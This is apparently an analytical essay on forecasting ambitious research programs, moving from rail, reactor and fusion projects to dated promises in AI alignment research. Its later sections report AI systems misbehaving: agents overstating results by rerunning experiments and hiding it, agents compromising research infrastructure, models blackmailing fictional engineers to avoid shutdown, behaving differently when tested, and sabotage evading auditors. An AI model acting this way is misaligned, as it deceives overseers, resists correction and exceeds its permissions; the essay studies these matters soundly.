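Denmark's signalling program, apparently the project in Themsen's study, shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. In 2009 the Danish parliament approved a plan to re-equip the main lines by 2021, according to Rigsrevisionen (2017), the national auditor. Railway Gazette reports that the last lines in eastern Denmark are now due in 2033, so the 12-year plan will take about 24. That delay is far outside the 80 percent range for rail projects and for technology projects worldwide, but within the range for British technology projects. Planners could not have known in 2009 which class would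 fit best.

Choosing past projects for comparison is harder for research, because the first program of its kind has no close predecessors. Suppose a government wants a new type of reactor within ten years. One adviser might compare it with other large reactor projects, and another with attempts to make an unproven energy technology work.

| Reference class | Programs | Ever worked | Worked on time | Chance of success on time |
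|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor projects | 40 | 36 | 12 | 30% |
| Unproven energy technologies | 40 | 8 | 2 | 5% |

Both comparisons are defensible, but one gives a probability of success on time six times as high as the other. Asking how much of the plan depends on discoveries is more useful than averaging the two probabilities to 17.5 percent, which would hide the disagreement. The first class is more relevant if engineers have already run a small version of the reactor, and the second is more relevant if nobody knows whether the reaction can sustain itself.

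Cantarelli and colleagues discuss a similar proposal to group projects by complexity and uniqueness as well as by industry. This might help with research, but it relies on judgment, which promoters can manipulate. They can call a program routine to get a low uplift, then call it unprecedented when someone mentions past failures. Choosing the classes before looking at their results, and publishing all of them, would make this harder.

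### The chance that it never works

The two advisers disagree mainly about whether the reactor will ever work. That is a different question from how late it will be, and a forecast should answer the two separately:

chance of success by a date = chance of ever succeeding × chance of meeting the date if it succeeds

A project's chance of meeting its date is the chance that its technology works multiplied by the chance of meeting the date if it does. For large reactor projects, this is 90 percent × 33 percent, or 30 percent. For unproven technologies, it is 20 percent × 25 percent, or 5 percent. The chance of meeting the date if the technology works is fairly similar for both, but the technology is 4.5 times as likely to work in large reactor projects.

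Flyvbjerg retells a story from Kahneman, who worked with a team developing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar groups had taken, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought his own team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. A forecaster who looked only at completed curriculums would have predicted the delay but missed the 40 percent chance that the project would never finish.

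A forecaster can use the same figures to update a forecast as time passes. Suppose half of the teams that eventually succeed finish within eight and a half years, and the teams that will fail are still trying then. Out of 100 teams, 30 have finished, 30 will finish later and 40 never will. A team still working has a 30 in 70 chance of finishing, or about 43 percent, down from 60 percent at the start. Its managers should therefore report a lower chance of success as well as a new date.

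A program's chance of success is very uncertain when estimated from only a few similar programs. If ten similar programs have all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate ten programs in a row would fail about 5 percent of the time. Most databases of cost overruns can't improve the estimate, because they contain only completed projects.

### Independent reviews and premortems

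A sponsor can also ask outsiders to check the technical case. Reviewers need access to test data and enough time to learn how the program works, which the temporary groups that reviewed the nuclear aircraft in the 1950s often lacked. In Edinburgh, Scottish ministers told the national transport agency to scale back its involvement in the city's tram project, and the inquiry concluded that this had removed important safeguards. Lord Hardie, who led the inquiry, also called the 2007 business cases "misleading" about the allowance for risk, according to The Independent. These findings suggest that continuing scrutiny might have helped, though we can't tell from one case how often it does.

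Sponsors can weaken a review by choosing sympathetic experts or, as with SDI, by asking a narrow question. Permanent reviewers know the program better but may become attached to it. Replacing some of them each year keeps most of the knowledge while bringing in people who have not defended earlier decisions.

A premortem brings out doubts inside the team. Before work starts, the members imagine that the project has already failed, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who developed the exercise, argued that it lets people raise problems without seeming disloyal. In a 2010 experiment, Klein and two colleagues found that students lost more confidence in a plan for a flu outbreak after a premortem than after other ways of criticizing it. The experiment did not test whether their lower confidence was more accurate.

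Managers can turn a premortem into a formality by filing the list of possible failures and leaving the plan unchanged. Team members may also list only outside events, such as budget cuts, and avoid criticizing the central idea. The exercise is more useful if someone must name an early test that would reveal each serious problem.

### Rules for stopping

A stopping rule sets in advance what result will end a program, so people can agree on it before they have careers and reputations to protect. The Nunn-McCurdy law applies a version of this to major American weapons programs. If the expected cost per weapon rises 25 percent above the current baseline or 50 percent above the original one, the Pentagon must cancel the program unless it certifies that the weapon is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. Congress added the test against the original baseline in 2006 because programs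 had been able to avoid the limit by adopting new baselines.

The exception is easy to use. In 2024 the Pentagon certified Sentinel, a new land-based nuclear missile, as essential after its estimated cost rose 81 percent. That may have been the right decision, but the rule doesn't bind officials who can always declare a program essential. It does make them defend the decision in public.

A rule based only on a date would have closed the National Ignition Facility ten years before it reached ignition. A better rule would specify the obstacle as well as the date. For example, funding could end unless experiments have shown by a certain year why the computer models were wrong. Scientists might try to satisfy this rule with a vague explanation, so it should also require them to predict the results of new experiments correctly.

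### Rival approaches and payment by milestone

Paying for rival approaches protects a sponsor if one fails. During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos worked on two designs for a plutonium bomb. In 1944 they found that the simpler one would not work, because the plutonium would start reacting too early. They moved most of their effort to the other design, which they tested successfully a year later. They might have lost many months if they had worked only on the simpler design.

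Contractors can present two versions of one idea as independent rivals, and legislators may keep funding both long after one has done better in tests. Sponsors can guard against this by giving every team the same test and deciding in advance how many teams will continue after it.

In 2006, NASA began funding rival companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It paid them fixed amounts for reaching milestones, such as completing design reviews, raising private money or flying test missions, and they had to cover their own overruns. The first two companies were SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough money, so NASA ended its agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million, and Orbital Sciences took its place. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in 2012 and Orbital's in 2013.

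The savings appear to have been large. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the traditional way would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX reported spending about $300 million. The comparison is rough because the first figure came from a cost model and the second from the company. But the approach did not make the schedule reliable, and SpaceX reached the station nearly three years later than it had first agreed. NASA had advantages that a research sponsor may lack, since engineers already knew how to reach orbit and the companies expected to sell NASA regular cargo flights afterward.

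The US government has since copied the approach for fusion. Paz-Soldan explains that companies in the program receive public money only when they reach agreed technical targets, and argues that the program needs to grow. In 2023 the Energy Department chose eight companies for a first round worth $46 million, less than 1 percent of what private fusion companies had raised by then. The payments limit the public's losses, but they are too small to do much to discourage companies from promising investors early dates.

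Companies can exploit milestone payments by negotiating easy targets. If a $100 million program pays $10 million for each of nine design reviews and $10 million for a working machine, a company can collect 90 percent of the money without building anything that works. Holding back half the money until the final test would give the company a stronger reason to finish, but small companies may not be able to wait that long for payment. A sponsor can instead tie the larger payments to early experiments on the hardest problem and have an independent laboratory judge the results.

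## Dated promises in AI alignment research

Organizations working on AI alignment have set dates for results that nobody yet knows how to achieve. Some of these dates are forecasts, and others are goals. A few statements are commitments to do something, such as using a certain amount of computing power. An organization mostly controls whether it keeps a commitment like this, but it can miss a research goal even if it does everything it planned.

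| Made in | By | Statement | Kind | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Goal | July 2027 |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Spend 20 percent of the computing power secured so far on that work | Commitment | July 2027 |
| Early 2024 | ARIA, a British research agency | Show that AI with mathematical safety guarantees can outperform existing systems | Goal | End of program, now 2027 |
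| April 2025 | Anthropic | Reliably detect most problems in AI models by looking inside them | Goal | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The same methods can diagnose even very advanced AI | Forecast | 2030 to 2035 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated research "intern" | Goal | September 2026 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Goal | March 2028 |

### OpenAI's four-year plan

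On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade.

OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". It added in a footnote that success would require evidence and arguments that convinced researchers in machine learning and AI safety. That is a better test than a company's own verdict, but OpenAI did not specify which researchers had to agree, or how many. Leike acknowledged that month that experts disagreed about which lines of research were most promising.

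The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, run it on a huge scale and have it work out how to align more capable systems. To trust this automated researcher, the team first had to train it on tasks that people struggle to grade, using other AI systems to help with the grading. The team would then search the system for bad behavior and for problems in its internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its tests could detect them.

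Leike explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research so that people could produce up to a thousand times as much. If people do only 1 percent of the work and the rest takes none of their time, their output rises a hundredfold. But they also have to check the AI systems' work. If checking a task takes 5 percent of the time that doing it would have taken, their output rises only about seventeenfold.

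| Share of tasks automated | Output without checking | Output with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 17 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 20 times |

With that much checking, output can rise at most twentyfold, however many tasks the team automates. The largest gains therefore required people to trust the automated researcher almost completely, and making an AI system trustworthy enough for that is a large part of the alignment problem.

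The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the related objection that a system able to invent new ideas, plan toward a goal and reason well about misalignment may already be dangerous, so its builders might have to solve alignment before using it. Leike replied that the system could do small, separate tasks without pursuing long-term goals of its own, and that researchers could measure dangerous skills such as lying or copying itself out of the company's computers. Filan pointed out that even a small task like choosing the next experiment requires understanding the overall aim. Leike thought people could supply that context and considered it an empirical question whether useful skills would appear before dangerous ones.

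He said he did not know what a method for aligning superintelligence, the last part of the plan, would look like, and he didn't think anyone else did. OpenAI's date thus depended on at least one discovery that the team's leader could not describe. The genome planners of 1990, by contrast, could already sequence DNA and mainly needed sequencing to become cheaper.

### The missing computing power

The team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. People may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves, so the researchers used a small model to stand in for them. They trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its teacher but below its own full ability.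 The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. This was an encouraging early result, but a small model's mistakes may not resemble human mistakes.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups.

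Six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) also reports that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. The sources were anonymous, but Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

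The commitment was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source said nobody had told the team whether the computing power would come in equal yearly amounts or mostly in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it would have owed 20. An even schedule would have provided about 4.4 units during the team's ten and a half months, but one weighted toward the end might have provided less than one. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to this team alone, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. Even so, the refusals are hard to reconcile with a company trying to meet the commitment. A yearly schedule published at the start would have made clear whether OpenAI breached it.

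Some of the work continued elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company, to lead alignment research. In June 2024 OpenAI published research by former members of the Superalignment team, who had identified 16 million patterns inside GPT-4, many of which people could interpret. OpenAI later disbanded a seven-person "mission alignment" team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, but that group had promoted the company's mission and was not a continuation of Superalignment.

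The four years end in July 2027, so the deadline has not passed. But in September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself and stays aligned. It also warned that alignment might not keep pace with more capable systems.

### Looking inside models by 2027

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model works internally, including what information it represents and how it uses that information to produce an answer. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

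Amodei's forecast in the same essay was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. This is a higher standard than the 2027 goal of detecting most problems, so the two are compatible, but quoting 2027 as his forecast for reliable diagnosis puts it at least three years too early. He also thought that extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and wanted interpretability to mature in time. The 2027 goal therefore seems to reflect when Anthropic thought it would need the method as much as how long it expected the research to take.

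A model is a network of simple units called neurons, most of which respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. This was an early obstacle for researchers, but they found that they could separate the jumble into "features", combinations of neurons that each correspond to something recognizable, such as hesitation or the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so this was probably 3 percent or less of the total.

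Researchers can also trace how features influence one another. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then helps activate one for Austin. By April 2025 they had traced only a small number of these circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

Anthropic has tried using interpretability to find faults in models. In one exercise, one group of researchers deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other groups found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. In September 2025 the company also used such tools to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed features related to recognizing a test. This finding is useful because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test is not safe, but the finding doesn't show what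 share of problems the tools can find.

That share is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. If a tool finds 80 of 100 planted flaws, it may still miss most of the flaws that arise naturally. "Reliably" also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose 10 of a model's 10,000 answers are deceptive, and a tool catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest answers. The tool will raise about 109 alarms, of which only 9 are correct. Amodei's essay gives no threshold for missed problems or false alarms, and "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year.

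Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a personal capacity in 2025 that people should not expect interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards. He was responding to an argument he had once accepted, that only interpretability could expose a deceptive AI, because the AI could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear but faking its internal workings would be much harder. Nanda agreed that tests of behavior have serious flaws but thought interpretability had equally serious ones. Its tools make errors and leave out part of what a model is doing, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot be sure there is none.

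Nanda recommended using interpretability alongside other checks, such as reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or setting traps that tempt it to misbehave. Like the layers of SDI's shield, imperfect checks help much less in combination if they share the same faults. Nanda hoped that internal and external checks would fail in different ways.

His argument does not show that Anthropic will miss its goal. He used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he was mainly concerned with superintelligence. A tool could detect most problems in the models of 2027 and still fall far short of that standard. He was also unsure what large numbers of automated researchers might achieve.

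### An automated intern, then a researcher

OpenAI returned to the Superalignment team's idea of automated research in October 2025, but the new system would work on making AI more capable as well as on aligning it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman also said the dates were internal goals that the company might completely fail to meet.

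On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, even some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. It published several measurements alongside the announcement:

- By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organization.
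- The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices.
- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.
- Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July.

The first two figures measure how much OpenAI used its agents, not how much research the agents got done. OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had also grown, which may explain some of the extra experiments. It also said that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these numbers had risen. The success rates are more relevant, but another AI system did the grading, and only for tasks whose outcome it could determine.

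More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction. But Altman's original phrase contained no threshold, so a stricter definition could have required agents to finish most multi-day tasks without help.

A month later the research group Epoch AI published a much harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked AI agents to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The agents had no internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of time on specialized AI chips. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent human-written paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two main models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had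 never seen that paper.

Neither method came close to matching the human one. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch allowed for its slower training and left out gains from improper reruns. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method look useful. If chance varies the score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both models had identified this problem before they repeated the runs. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

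Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training also fell short of the human result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Epoch concluded that thinking of ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

| | OpenAI's intern goal | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Well-defined tasks chosen by researchers | A whole research project, starting with the idea |
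| Human help | Direction and corrections | None after the instructions |
| Standard | OpenAI's own definition and measurements | The gain from one published human method |
| Judge | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Result | Goal reached | 15 percent of the human gain at best |

The two results are compatible, because a useful intern may be unable to run a project alone. Epoch's test is closer to the goal for March 2028, but it is also severe, since the comparison was a human success good enough to publish. Most human teams given the same task and budget might have failed too. One research problem is too little to show how far AI is from doing research in general, and Owen and Bye themselves describe progress as exceptionally fast.

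*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers behind those questions rejected the results. Newer models do save time when people are in charge. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This kind of help is closer to what OpenAI means by an intern, though the study compared two AI models and did not test people working without AI.

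An independent check may become harder as the 2028 date approaches. In November 2026, METR, which tests AI systems, found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, which was the Superalignment team's original idea. But its 2028 goal sets no date for solving alignment. In July 2026 the company temporarily shut down part of its training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

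### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million program run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA originally hoped to provide the kind of safety guarantees that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple, the program's first director, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

The central idea was a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a computer had checked a proof of its safety. Experts and AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, such as a power grid, and define what counts as harm. Another AI system would then search for a proof that the chance of harm stayed below a set limit. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small, trusted program could do the checking, and people would not have to trust the AI system that found the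 proof.

One of Dalrymple's examples limits the chance of harming someone to less than 1 in 10,000. To support that limit with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 30,000 independent trials with no harmful result, and the finding would apply only to conditions like those tested. A proof can cover every condition in the mathematical model, but it doesn't guarantee safety if the model leaves out something important about the real world.

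Dalrymple wanted the program to demonstrate, by its end, a safeguarded system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field. Full use of the system in that field had to be worth billions of pounds. This was a fairly specific test for a research program. He also hoped that success would persuade the world to use the most advanced AI only behind such safeguards, which was far less certain.

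ARIA changed the plan in November 2025, just before it was due to choose a team to adapt advanced AI models for the work. That team would have reported against technical milestones until the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

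ARIA then canceled its planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. After taking over as director, Ammann published a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026.

| | Plan of 2024 | Plan of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Adapt advanced models for the program | Canceled, with £18 million moved to software tools |
| Uses | Fields such as energy, telecommunications and supply chains | Cybersecurity first, other fields later |
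| Wider aim | International agreement to use gatekeepers | A society better able to withstand AI risks |
| Success | Beat existing operations in one valuable field, with safety guarantees | Credible examples on important systems, and the tools to produce them |

The new standard for success is easier to meet, because "credible" examples leave more room for judgment than a comparison with existing operations. Ammann also expects the most important uses to come after the program ends, when it will be harder to tell how much credit the program deserves. But ARIA explained the changes publicly and kept the 2024 plan online, so anyone can still judge the program by its original promises. ARIA also acknowledged on its program page, *Safeguarded AI*, that events had disproved one of its assumptions, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

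Earlier programs mostly rebaselined after slow progress. The work in ARIA's program was not obviously late, but the technology around it advanced faster than planned. Advances in missiles similarly affected the nuclear bomber program, but they made the airplane unnecessary, whereas better AI could make ARIA's tools more useful. ARIA's program is due to end in December 2027.

### An open admission of failure

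The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, was one of the first organizations to work on alignment. In 2017 it began looking for an alternative to the usual machine learning methods that would produce AI whose reasoning people could understand. It set no public date for a result. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained that it would keep most of this research private by default.

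In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He explained in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that neither he nor the institute's cofounder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. He thought that alignment work had to succeed before advanced AI arrived, so a project that was moving too slowly should be replaced by something with a better chance.

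Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the research and others moved to new projects. MIRI had spent about $7.4 million that year and depended on donations, so admitting failure could have cost it money. It held no formal fundraiser that winter and told donors it would make its case when its plans were more solid. But it had already received more than $6 million in 2020, which made admitting failure less of a financial risk.

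MIRI's leaders could end their project without persuading a legislature or a contractor, and they had no promised date to defend. They also remained pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment, so ending it did not mean conceding that a rival had been right. Most of the research was private, so outsiders could not check the progress reported in 2019 or work out for themselves why the project had failed.

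## Which of these patterns threaten alignment programs

MIRI had not promised a date, so nobody outside the institute was relying on one. The companies that set dates for alignment also build the AI systems to be aligned, so a wrong forecast can affect what they release. Six patterns from earlier programs could make their forecasts unreliable, but some apply to alignment much better than others.

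| Pattern | Earlier case | Fit with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed end state | The Fifth Generation plan for nearly human intelligence | Strong |
| The promiser chooses and grades the measures | NASA's choice of marginal or average cost | Partial |
| Rivals or AI capabilities set the date | Apollo, which still met its deadline | Strong |
| One early technical bet | Logic programming in Japan | Weak |
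| No test under the conditions that matter | SDI's software | Strong |
| Sponsors gain from optimism | The nuclear aircraft's contractors | Partial |

### No agreed end state

Anyone could check the human genome sequence against a published limit on errors, but alignment has no such standard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote his own definition of solving the problem before proposing a way to do it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), his aim is to control an AI system's motivations well enough that it does not turn against people even when it could succeed. Researchers who accept that aim could still disagree about what evidence would show that a company had reached it.

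Alignment programs also lack agreed measurements. Qualitative arguments still dominate discussion of which training pressures make a trait more common, so Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to calculate this. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Anthropic's published roadmap of its main safety goals had no goal for alignment. Omitting one avoids a false promise but leaves outsiders without a goal to check progress against.

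The problem of poorly defined goals applies strongly only to promises to solve alignment as a whole. Narrower problems are easier to define. Researchers have public tests for deception, flattery and several other faults, so a company could promise to reduce one of them by a set amount.

### Companies that grade their own work

OpenAI used its own definition and measurements to declare that it had met its research-intern goal, and no outsider was responsible for confirming it. But AI companies let outsiders examine some of their work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent tests of the company's newest model, and Apollo has announced a pilot project to run evaluations inside OpenAI.

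Even preparing for an outside check can reveal mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three security incidents from tests of Claude's hacking skills, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and published what had happened.

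That is more openness than the Pentagon showed about the X-ray laser, so the pattern only partly fits. But the companies still decide what outsiders see and whether a goal counts as met.

### Dates that do not come from the research

The 2027 goal for interpretability that Amodei announced seems to be based partly on when Anthropic will need the method, and needing a method by a certain date is no reason to think it will be ready by then.

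Suppose an alignment method is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and dangerously capable AI at any time in the next five. If the two arrival times are independent, the chance that the method comes first is 25 percent.

| Change | Chance the method comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Dangerous AI arrives two years later | 45% |
| Alignment research goes twice as fast | 50% |
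| Alignment research and AI development both go twice as fast | 25% |

The last row is a problem for plans to automate research, because the same AI agents can speed up both kinds of work. The second row is close to Amodei's argument for restricting chip exports to China. He thought a lead of one or two years would let American companies spend some of that time on interpretability. If both countries reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected competition to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

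The pattern of setting dates for political reasons fits alignment programs closely. Apollo's date was also political, and NASA met it, but its engineers had a workable route to the Moon. If they had been late, astronauts could still have landed in 1971. An alignment method that arrives after the systems it was meant for may be too late to help.

### One early technical bet

ICOT kept to logic programming for eleven years, whereas alignment researchers work on many methods at once. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defends this portfolio approach on the grounds that the company did not know whether alignment would be easy, hard or impossible, and wanted research that would be useful in each case. The company also said it had little attachment to its current plans. ARIA dropped a large part of its program within two years when the technology changed.

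Alignment methods may be less independent than they appear, because several companies hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining research. If three independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of working, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one works. If all three also needed a trustworthy automated researcher, and there were a 50 percent chance of getting one, that chance would fall to 39 percent. For now this pattern fits alignment programs only weakly, because researchers can still switch between methods. It would fit them better if researchers stopped pursuing work that they could do without automated researchers.

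### No test under the conditions that matter

Parnas argued that nobody could rehearse a nuclear attack well enough to trust SDI's software. Carlsmith describes a similar problem for AI. Developers need to know how a system will behave when it has a real chance of escaping human control, but they can safely test it only when it has no such chance.

An AI system may also recognize that it is being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can do this and already adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator. Missile defense did not have this problem, because Soviet missiles would not have behaved better during American tests. Anthropic warned in 2023 that if alignment is impossible, the evidence might look encouraging until very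 powerful systems exist.

AI developers have one advantage over SDI's programmers because people use their systems every day and some failures appear while they are still small. Anthropic describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. In 2025, researchers found that models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's follow-up to that work. Researchers can study and correct such failures, but only in systems that people can still switch off. The comparison with SDI applies strongly to more capable systems.

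### Sponsors who gain from optimism

AI companies earn money by releasing their systems, so they benefit when customers and governments believe alignment is under control. Yet many of their staff are publicly worried. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's cofounders signed it, but no chief executive had.

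*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is a public version of a document that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote for colleagues. In it, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. Livermore's director, by contrast, stopped Roy Woodruff from sending his corrections about the X-ray laser.

Bias could also enter through the AI systems that companies use to assess risks. The researcher Owain Evans found that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when a user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Evans, reports that this did not happen when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The finding concerns investment advice, but a similar bias in a safety assessment would be hard to notice. This pattern only partly fits alignment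 programs, because the incentive is strong but dissent is much more open than it was in SDI or the nuclear aircraft program.

### Why a wrong date can be dangerous

If a fusion plant is ten years late, investors lose money and the country burns other fuels for longer, but a company that wrongly believes alignment is on schedule may release a system it should have held back. How likely that is depends on whether the method works and how good the final test is.

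Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that an alignment method works. If it works, the system is safe and always passes the test. If it fails, the system is unsafe but still has a 50 percent chance of passing. Out of 100 such systems, 60 are safe and pass, and 20 of the 40 unsafe ones pass as well. A system that has passed therefore has a 20 in 80 chance of being unsafe, or 25 percent. In general:

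chance that a passed system is unsafe = (1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance that the method works and f is the chance that an unsafe system passes.

| Chance the method works | Unsafe systems pass 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 60% | 6% | 25% | 38% |
| 30% | 19% | 54% | 68% |

Optimism about the research makes a passed test look more reassuring than it is. With the 50 percent test, managers who give the method a 90 percent chance of working will think a system that passes carries a 5 percent risk. If the true chance is 30 percent, the risk is 54 percent.

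Whether to release the system also depends on the possible harm. At a 25 percent risk, releasing it is worthwhile on average only if the harm from an unsafe system is less than three times the benefit of a safe one. At a 6 percent risk, release is still worthwhile on average if the harm is up to 15 times the benefit. Both risks are far too high to justify release if an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe.

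Few measurements of f exist. In one experiment, Anthropic tested auditing on five models, three of which were saboteurs that made no attempt to hide it. A human auditor working with AI tools distinguished all three from the two harmless models, while an automated auditor working alone found only one. The human auditor's result is encouraging, but an auditor who misses 63 percent of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. Saboteurs that hid their intentions would presumably be harder to catch.

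### When training defeats the measure

A test can also become less reliable because of how developers use it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a case at Google. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of trouble.

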